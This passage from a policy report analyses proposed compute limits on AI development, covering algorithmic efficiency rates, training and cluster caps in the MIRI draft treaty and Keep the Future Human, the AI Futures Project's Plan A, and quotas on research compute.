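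None of these policies limited compute directly. Anthropic's came closest, because the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic revised the 4-fold trigger but kept it, and lengthened the time-based interval to six months. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause in cases where Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

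### Limits that their authors can remove

Companies have adopted private limits quickly, and the best of them are very specific. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each chose a multiple without waiting for a legislature, and two companies agreed on compute thresholds while the European Commission was still considering whether to update its threshold. Microsoft's original cap shows that a company worth trillions of dollars will accept a limit on its training runs if it gets enough in return.

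But companies can drop such limits just as quickly. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced a ban on AGI work and a cap on model size in one negotiation, then removed most of AGI's role in their contract six months later. Only the two of them had to agree, even though the original clause was supposed to protect the public. A company that sets a limit for itself doesn't need anyone's agreement to remove it. Anthropic's revised promise makes the pressure from competitors explicit, since whether the company would pause now depends on how close they are. Shared limits of the kind that several AI companies called for in 2026 could ease that pressure, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. The companies would also still need an outsider who could enforce the agreement.

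## How far a compute limit slows AI progress

A compute cap limits only the physical part of effective compute. As developers find methods that get more out of the same chips, the cap constrains them less.

### How quickly better methods erode a cap

Suppose a law caps training runs at a fixed size, and a dangerous model would need ten times that much compute with today's methods. The cap keeps the model out of reach until efficiency has risen tenfold. If efficiency is multiplied by r each year, then:

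years until a tenfold gain = log 10 ÷ log r

The answer is 2.1 years if efficiency triples every year, 1.3 years if it grows sixfold and about 10 months if it grows sixteenfold.

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The rate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates of three to four times a year, including a guess of about four by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of only 1.6 times a year when the size of the model and its dataset stay fixed.

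The sixteenfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the minimum compute needed to reach a given test score fell. The median across score levels was 16-fold per year, and a subjectively weighted average was 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year and gives a best guess of 10-fold.

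| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers | Time until a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Fixed model and dataset size | 4.9 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Middle case, for illustration | 6× | | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | All training | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI, median | 16× | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 10 months |
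| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 7 months |

All of these rates are uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy to track progress for long. Trends fitted to a handful of models sometimes imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold a year. The 2024 paper assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI reports a criticism that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the author acknowledges that the data leave out proprietary models without good compute estimates, but would usually expect this to make the estimate too low.

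Another problem with applying MIRI's rates to a universal cap is that they describe how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached, often by learning from the leader's published methods or outputs. If a cap bound everyone, nobody would be ahead to copy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, similarly cautions that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they produce new ones. The lower rates are therefore a better guide for a cap that starts before anyone has built the dangerous model. The catch-up rates matter if the cap starts too late or leaves out a country where developers continue to scale up.

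The delay a cap causes is also shorter than the wait for a tenfold gain, because the model would have taken some time to arrive anyway. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year. If a cap freezes the largest run at its current size when it would otherwise have grown 4.5-fold a year, the tenfold gain takes 25 months at the threefold rate instead of about 11, a delay of about 14 months. At the sixteenfold rate, the delay is three and a half months. If the largest runs have already stopped growing that fast, as the public record since Grok 4 suggests, a cap delays developers even less.

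### Gains that need scale

These calculations assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate when training runs stop growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

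Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. Epoch AI estimates from their results that it was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale). Much of what looked like steady discovery may therefore have come from using a few old discoveries at ever larger scale, and a compute cap would stop further gains from that source.

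The paper's weak point is its extrapolation from small experiments. The largest model had about 29 million parameters, and the paper extends the results to compute several orders of magnitude greater than it tested. The experiments also didn't test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI thinks explains much of the recent progress. Epoch AI notes that models continued to improve over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the view that progress depends mainly on scale.

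Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In a simple model where capability depends on training compute (T) and the quality of the algorithms (A), a cap on T limits how much better algorithms can help. With T capped at 10 units, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing. However, developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a lasting cap, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work well at the permitted size, as academic groups with few chips already do. A cap would probably slow efficiency gains at first, then lose some of that effect as research adapts.

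### What a training cap leaves free

Training caps, like the thresholds in AI law, don't count the compute that reasoning models use while answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to these models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That would close the entire gap in the example above. Developers have already made most of this gain, so reasoning models would offset a cap introduced now only to the extent that their reasoning improves further.

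*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 in a system that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. But the parameters that Cunningham and colleagues use imply that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes very roughly 9 to 90 times as much compute at run time, and making up for Ansari's hundredfold cut takes 90 to 8,000 times as much. (The underlying estimates are from 2023 and may be out of date.) A company could supply that much compute for a few important research problems, but hardly for millions of customers. A training cap therefore leaves its largest gap in a company's own research, and a quota that counts internal inference would close that gap.

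Reinforcement learning creates a second gap if the cap applies to each run separately. A developer could improve a model's coding in one run and its mathematics in the next, keeping each run below the cap. A cumulative count like the EU's adds up successive stages, so to stay under a cap counted that way, the developer would have to train separate models and combine them. Nobody outside the companies can say how much ability this would add. Cunningham and colleagues note that the scaling laws for reinforcement learning, which relate compute to results, remain largely unpublished.

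Distillation can save much more compute, but it needs a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. At that ratio, a model that needed ten times the cap could be copied using about 30 percent of the cap. This is an old and favourable case, and the saving for a frontier model could be quite different. Distillation helps a developer catch up with a model trained before the cap or in a country without one, but it helps far less with surpassing the best existing model.

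Multiplying these savings by the fastest rates in the table would double-count some of the gain from reasoning models, because Epoch AI's and MIRI's estimates already include training after the first stage.

The AI Futures Project warns that even during a complete pause on training, companies could generate data for later use, and their staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

### When AI systems do the research

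So far, the pace of efficiency gains has depended mostly on human researchers and their experiments. If AI systems could do the research, a company could have the equivalent of millions of researchers, and efficiency might grow far faster than the rates above. How much faster would depend on whether the extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips to test their ideas on.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use two inputs, compute for experiments (K) and research labour (L), which can be human or AI:

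research output = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ sets the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula reduces to:

research output = 2KL ÷ (K + L)

Start with one unit of each input, then add AI labour and leave compute unchanged:

| Labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
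|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research output, because the researchers end up waiting for chips. At an elasticity of 0.8, output could rise 16-fold before compute stopped it, so compute can be a bottleneck and still leave room for a dramatic acceleration. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

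Doubling research effort also less than doubles the pace of progress, because parallel teams duplicate each other's work, and new ideas may get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1 and fixed compute, growth becomes explosive only if past discoveries make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have caused the explosion. They find this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, growth can become explosive as long as the growing number of AI researchers outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

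AI researchers also run on chips, so if a regulator cuts all of a company's research compute to a quarter, the company has a quarter of the chips for experiments and a quarter for AI researchers. Under the formula, research output initially falls to a quarter too, whatever the elasticity (ignoring the humans, who would matter little by then). Efficiency gains would then gradually let the company run more AI researchers on the remaining chips. The effect of a limit that covers only experiments would depend on the elasticity, because the company could move chips from experiments to AI researchers.

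### Why the estimates of the bottleneck disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and researchers are good substitutes. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

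The first version of the analysis gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily and limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. The second version counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Each of those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though individual operations got cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

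Both results come from the same companies, and the disagreement is about what counts as a useful experiment. The first version is closer to the truth if researchers can learn what they need from small tests, and the second is closer if they need tests near frontier scale. Gundlach and colleagues' finding supports the second version, because an improvement that helps only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. But AI systems that do research might become better than humans at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would ease the bottleneck.

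The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs only 10 percent. The definitions may differ, but this makes a fixed ratio of one to three hard to trust. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way, their first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They call this qualitatively similar, although it falls on the other side of 1. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, since the ceiling at 0.89 would be about 300-fold. Both economists also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*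 (2026), a later model of automated research, leaves out the experimental bottleneck.

Under the second version, a cap on only the size of single training runs would relieve the bottleneck that was supposed to slow AI researchers down. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the size of a frontier run. If a cap freezes the size of the frontier run while the company's research compute triples every year, the number of experiments it can run also triples every year.

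Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress would already speed itself up if compute and human labour were held constant. In their model, it would if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points on the index since early 2025. That works out at 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and the engineers' figure is probably too high.

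But the 15 percent threshold assumes that efficiency triples every year. With Epoch AI's tenfold rate and all else equal, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. The uncertainty about past efficiency gains is large enough to reverse the answer. A small experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, points towards slower gains in the future. Its agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model and quickly found cheap improvements, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

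### The overhang

A cap on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips. When the cap ends, they can suddenly train with all the chips they have accumulated. Critics call this unused potential an overhang. If a developer's chips grow 3.3-fold a year, in line with recent world growth, then after a two-year cap it could start a training run 11 times as large as the cap allowed the day before. At the 2.25-fold rate that Dean (2025) expected in *Compute Forecast*, the run would be five times as large. After a three-year cap, the runs would be 36 and 11 times as large.

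Such a jump would skip the intermediate models on which developers and regulators might have noticed problems. It wouldn't by itself make powerful AI arrive sooner, because without the cap the developer would have reached the same scale by then or earlier. The objection is therefore weak if the cap buys time for specific safety work, and stronger if the cap is likely to collapse before anyone uses that time.

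Methods that need scale could make the jump larger. In the extreme formula above, suppose researchers have raised A to 1,000 while the cap held T at 10. Lifting T to 100 then raises capability from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold gain from ten times the compute. This example may be too pessimistic, since researchers would struggle to find or test such methods without large runs. The overhang would also shrink if the cap made chips less valuable and companies bought fewer of them.

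The AI Futures Project's external-inference minimum would keep chips busy serving customers, which would make a cap cheaper but wouldn't remove the overhang. A company that had used 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research could go back to 64 percent, the share in Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, and more than quadruple its research compute almost overnight.

One remedy is to raise the limit in steps and test the models after each one. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the abilities of internal models and adjust its compute requirements accordingly. Raising the limit in steps takes longer because the stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. After a two-year cap with chips growing 3.3-fold a year, the limit would catch up with the stock of chips in about 18 months if it doubled every three months, but would take more than five years if it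 rose by half every three months.

Another remedy is to limit chip production as well as chip use, so that less unused compute builds up. This would also slow the other work that AI chips do, and it would make any secret stockpile a larger share of the world's compute. A cap that tightens as algorithms improve would hold back AI capabilities for longer, but it would leave even more compute unused when it ended.

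## Fixed caps on training runs, clusters and running systems

The main proposals for hard limits on AI computing differ by a factor of a thousand. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets its limit at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest known training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster in this report's first worked example could reach that limit in about seven hours.

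### Four proposals

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) draft a treaty whose main provision is this cap. They define compute to include the resources used to run AI systems as well as to train them. Their plan would let an international project called MAGIC exceed the cap. One critic objected that if the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, but if it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, then it is dangerous for MAGIC to exceed it too.

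The other three proposals are compared below. The third is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast.

| Proposal | What it caps | Starting level | How the level changes | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | Total compute behind any AI output | 10^27 FLOP | An international agency can lower or raise it | Prohibited |
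| | Speed of a running AI system | 10^20 FLOP/s | Same | Prohibited |
| Scher and colleagues | New training runs | 10^24 FLOP | A technical body changes it, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Prohibited, with exceptions for uses judged safe |
| | Further training of older models | 10^23 FLOP | Same | Prohibited |
| | Clusters outside monitored facilities | 16 H100-equivalents | Same | Owners must move the chips or accept monitoring |
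| Plan A | Abilities of new models | Rises to the level of top human geniuses by the mid-2030s | The US and China raise it together | Developers wait until the ceiling rises |

The first two caps are so far apart because they have different purposes. Aguirre's cap in Keep the Future Human is meant to prevent superintelligence. He concedes that unless a compute limit is quite low, it probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. For AGI he relies mainly on liability law, with the harshest rules for systems that are very capable, very general and able to act on their own. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

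Aguirre's limit is somewhat stricter than it looks, because he counts every computation that contributed to an output. If a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) learned from the outputs of another such model, the total would already be about 10^27 FLOP. Even so, a developer could comply today without giving up any model it is known to have trained.

Many existing models took more compute to train than the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and Llama 3.1 405B 38 times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so the draft would let people keep using existing models and limit only how much compute they could use to improve them. DeepSeek used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a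 fifth of R1's total, on the stage after pre-training, which is eight times what the draft would allow.

A developer would need permission for each new run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, and estimate the total compute in advance. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The draft also covers number formats, which complicate other counting rules. A developer must count the higher of its actual operations and their 16-bit equivalent, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower the count.

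### Why a training cap needs a cluster limit

A cap on total compute doesn't tell a regulator which computers to watch. Any computer will pass 10^24 operations if it runs for long enough, and a large cluster can do so before anyone notices. A second limit, on the size of clusters that nobody monitors, sets a minimum time for breaking the first:

minimum time = training cap ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

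The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At half utilisation and 16-bit speed:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

The same cluster would need nearly 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 operations of a training run like Grok 4's. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives 730 days for 10^24 FLOP instead of four years, which is consistent with the H100's faster 8-bit speed. The shorter figure is safer for regulators because developers now train at 8 bits.

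What matters is the ratio between the two limits. Under Keep the Future Human, the strictest hardware controls start at clusters of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size would take 63 years at half utilisation to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre therefore leaves much larger clusters alone and still has a longer minimum time, because his training cap is so much higher. (His notes equate 10^18 FLOP/s with only about 100 of Nvidia's B200s. That is right for operations on very short numbers, but at 16 bits it would take about 440.)

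A cluster limit also needs a definition of a cluster. In the MIRI draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if the chips work on a job together. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. Three servers in one building, each with eight H100s, would exceed the limit, as would a single rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer chips. Owners also couldn't rotate chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

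Scher and colleagues chose 16 because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. This will change as chips get cheaper. Keep the Future Human cites a finding that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 30 percent a year. If that continued, the same cluster would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, and the rule would start to apply to hobbyists and small laboratories. The limit is also hard to enforce for the smallest clusters it covers. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

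A minimum time gives little protection at large data centres that inspectors know about. A hundred thousand H100s could break the MIRI draft's training cap in one working day, so inspectors would have to prevent a forbidden run instead of detecting it afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that a country which left the agreement could build superintelligence before others could intervene. Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them might increase the time that country would need to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using current AI.

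### Is 16 chips too strict?

One reader of the MIRI draft objected that 2,000 years is far longer than the agreement could last. He argued that training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP have not caused a catastrophe, so the rules should allow anything clearly weaker. He would accept an unmonitored cluster that took 50 years to reach today's frontier. After allowing for algorithms becoming ten times as efficient, he calculated a limit of about 64 H100s.

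A member of the drafting team replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of training cap. The draft caps training at 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and 64 H100s running at 8-bit precision would reach that total in about six months. Another reader added that a cluster this small doesn't have enough memory to train a frontier model.

A bigger problem with the objection is that a tenfold gain in efficiency is far too little for 50 years. At the threefold yearly rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a tenfold gain would take only about two years. If that rate held at small scale, 64 H100s could match today's largest known run with one year of training after about five years of progress, and 16 H100s could do so after a little over six. Quadrupling the limit would therefore shorten the protection by about 15 months. That is a real loss, but stopping the improvement in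 algorithms, or failing to, would have a much larger effect.

This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. They calculate that if efficiency triples each year, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, but they dislike it and say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, small clusters would become dangerous more slowly, though it would be risky to rely on that.

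### Caps on running systems

Training caps matter less once someone has trained a model that can do AI research. From then on, a cap on running systems limits the size of the AI workforce.

A rough calculation shows how large that workforce could be. Take a model that uses 10^11 parameters for each token, and suppose that each AI worker produces 50 tokens a second. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter:

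operations per worker = 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 FLOP/s

Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so assume that an H100 runs at 20 percent of its peak speed:

workers per H100 = (10^15 × 0.2) ÷ 10^13 = 20

| Chips | AI workers |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s, the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored sites | 320 |
| 100,000 H100s, which reach Keep the Future Human's 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 million |
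| 261,000 H100-equivalents, 15 percent of what OpenAI used in December 2025 | 5.2 million |
| 1.74 million H100-equivalents, all of what OpenAI used | 35 million |

These AI workers run around the clock, so each works about four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour week. The number of workers per chip depends heavily on the assumptions. A model ten times as large would allow only two per H100, and long documents would reduce the number further. But a chip with faster memory might reach 40 percent utilisation, which would double the workforce without raising the peak speed that the cap limits. If researchers got the same ability from a tenth of the parameters, the same chips would support ten times as many workers. A cap on running systems therefore weakens over time, as a training cap does, and regulators would have to lower it to hold the workforce steady.

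Keep the Future Human applies its limit of 10^20 FLOP/s to each AI system, not to each company. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 17 systems at the limit. Whether that is a loophole depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's way of counting would seem to group agents that read each other's work, such as a team of AI researchers sharing code and results, but not a chatbot's separate conversations with customers. This is a good way to draw the line. But his count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input, so a company could try to divide a huge AI research team into several systems by having employees rewrite the messages that pass between the agents.

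The MIRI draft does not cap running systems. It lets monitored data centres run existing models in any number, because Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to take effect before those models become dangerous. They accept that if a model could largely automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. The draft as written is therefore a plan for the period before AGI. If it came into force later, even the 320 workers at an unmonitored site could be doing forbidden research.

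Plan A permits a far larger workforce. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes millions to billions of AIs at the level of human geniuses in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). By the calculation above, a billion workers would need 50 million H100s, roughly the total that chip makers will have sold by the end of 2026 if sales keep growing as they did in 2025. Plan A tries to control what these workers do instead of keeping their number small. They would run in data centres that the United States and China both audit, and AIs from other companies and countries would monitor what they do.

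Plan A allows only a limited fraction of the world's inference to run under "zero data retention", where an AI provider keeps no record of what customers ask or what the model answers, because this inference is harder to supervise. It also bans open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without a provider. Even 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be enough to run about 3 million AI workers with no record of their activity. A defence of the plan in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* claims that it would still work fairly well with a much larger private fraction and without the ban on open weights. If so, these limits are less essential to the plan than the audits of declared data centres, which raise their own privacy objections.

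Plan A doesn't limit ordinary computers unless their number grows greatly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a secret AI project would need 5 to 10 percent of all the world's computers, which nobody could gather unnoticed. If consumer hardware production seems likely to double, Plan A suggests either capping it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so they can't train AI.

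### Halting or slowing in stages

Scher and colleagues propose halting AI progress for as long as it takes to learn how to build superintelligence safely, potentially decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. Since nobody knows how hard the problem is, they want an agreement that can last, though governments could end it early. They doubt that AI systems could solve the problem quickly, because early AGIs may not be trustworthy or good enough at safety research.

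Plan A aims to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers would keep training stronger models during the early 2030s, under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They would pause in the middle of the decade and use the genius-level AIs for research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons not to go more slowly:

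- The agreement may collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Alexander's count.
- The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips. It estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous training will eventually fit on hardware that a university could own.

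All three are reasons to use the time well, but they don't show that going further up the scale is safe. Plan A's pause comes after developers have built AIs that can do research as well as the best humans, which are the systems the MIRI draft is meant to prevent. If the agreement collapsed then, each country would have the models and chips for a very rapid race. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a similar criticism from Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, who calls the plan's growing stock of compute "dry tinder" because governments or companies could quickly redirect it to capabilities research. The halt leaves far less compute to redirect, but it has to last longer and produces no stronger AIs to help with the safety work.

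The two camps disagree less than their plans suggest. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that Plan A's pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. In the discussion of its announcement, the project also calls Plan S, a much longer halt, a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

A participant in that discussion favours a third option: heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. It would answer Davidson's criticism, and *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that it would be easier to enforce than the original, which relies more on slowing algorithmic research. Inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to measure research ideas. His estimate assumes that a chip shortage would greatly slow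 research done by AI systems, but the economic evidence on that is inconclusive.

### Choosing the level

Regulators can't test a model before it's trained, so they have to cap compute, but they can't calculate how much compute is dangerous. MIRI explains that companies' scaling laws can predict how well a larger model will predict text if methods and data stay the same. They don't predict the size at which a model could automate AI research, and methods and data are improving quickly.

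One way to choose a level is to start from the largest run that has caused no disaster, then subtract a margin for better algorithms. None of the proposals uses an explicit formula, but a simple one would be:

cap = largest run with a safe record ÷ expected gain in efficiency before the next revision

Take Grok 4 as the largest run. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one or two years after it is written, so allow two years:

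| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over two years | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10× | 100× | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 16× | 256× | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth of Grok 4's total. Efficiency gains would use up that margin in nearly six years if efficiency tripled each year, and in a little over two years if it grew sixteenfold each year. The cap looks reasonable for an agreement that will take years to negotiate and may be hard to tighten, though it looks extreme next to current models. Keep the Future Human's cap of 10^27 FLOP is above the largest known run, so it has no margin. If efficiency tripled each year, a model trained at that cap two years from now would match one trained with 9 × 10^27 FLOP today, about 18 times the largest known run.

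A model's safe record is also limited evidence, because it covers only what people have done with the model so far. MIRI notes that tests often fail to reveal everything a model can do. AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anyone who takes this risk seriously should base the cap on a smaller training run than Grok 4's.

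A low cap, however, forbids useful models. It is also harder to enforce, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than a run of 10^26 on 100,000. The threshold for monitoring must also be high enough that nobody crosses it by accident. Reaching MIRI's threshold of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week, so ordinary users won't reach it.

The right level for a cap also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about unemployment might want to prevent any improvement on current models, since even small gains could eliminate jobs. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, which probably lies some way beyond the current frontier, but it sets the cap below that frontier because it doesn't know how far away superintelligence is.

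### Lowering and raising the cap

A fixed cap has to be lowered over time to keep out the same abilities. The United States only raised its computer export limits in the 1990s, and every increase pleased the companies they restricted. Each reduction in a training cap would instead ban training runs that had been legal until then. Arms control offers some precedent for limits below current levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the major naval powers to scrap dozens of warships. Scher and colleagues caution that such precedents show a measure is politically possible, not that it will work.

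In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the caps immediately if waiting would create a security risk. To last beyond 30 days, the change needs approval from a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. This emergency power is useful if a breakthrough suddenly reduces the compute needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 7.2. Another breakthrough of that size would justify cutting the cap from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

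But either country could restore the old cap after a month by withholding approval. A better rule would lower the cap on a schedule unless both countries agreed to stop, so that neither could keep it too high alone. If the cap fell threefold a year, it would drop from 10^24 to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in four years, nearly down to the draft's monitoring threshold. At that point, almost any serious training would be illegal. The research ban is meant to make such steep cuts unnecessary.

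Regulators would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving. Scher and colleagues propose measuring this partly by testing the models that developers train with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. These tests may understate progress, because training runs of that size can use only approved methods, and a developer with a forbidden method would try it in smaller runs that nobody inspects. A regulator could reduce this problem by having its own researchers train a model of fixed size every few months with the best methods they could find, though these researchers would need an exemption from the research ban.

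The proposals set very different conditions for raising a cap. Keep the Future Human suggests waiting for something like a mathematical proof that more powerful systems are safe. Scher and colleagues' conditions include years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Plan A asks for less at first. Its ceiling can rise to the level of human geniuses as long as developers can keep the AIs contained in secure data centres. It says much less about how the two governments would decide whether developers can contain them.

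## Quotas on the share of compute spent on AI research

A share quota limits the fraction of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable. The company can still train a model of any size that fits within its allowance. A share quota spares regulators from deciding how many operations make a training run dangerous, which a fixed cap on training requires and nobody knows how to calculate. The AI Futures Project has published two versions. The August 2026 version sets minimums for other uses of compute, and Larsen and Dean's November version sets a maximum for capabilities research.

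### From a log of jobs to a quota

Under the November plan, a company logs every job on its chips, including who or what started the job, how many chip-hours it took and which code, data or model it used. The company then sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, using both AI classifiers and people, and converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. Larsen and Dean show how a hypothetical company's disclosure might change under a quota:

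| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
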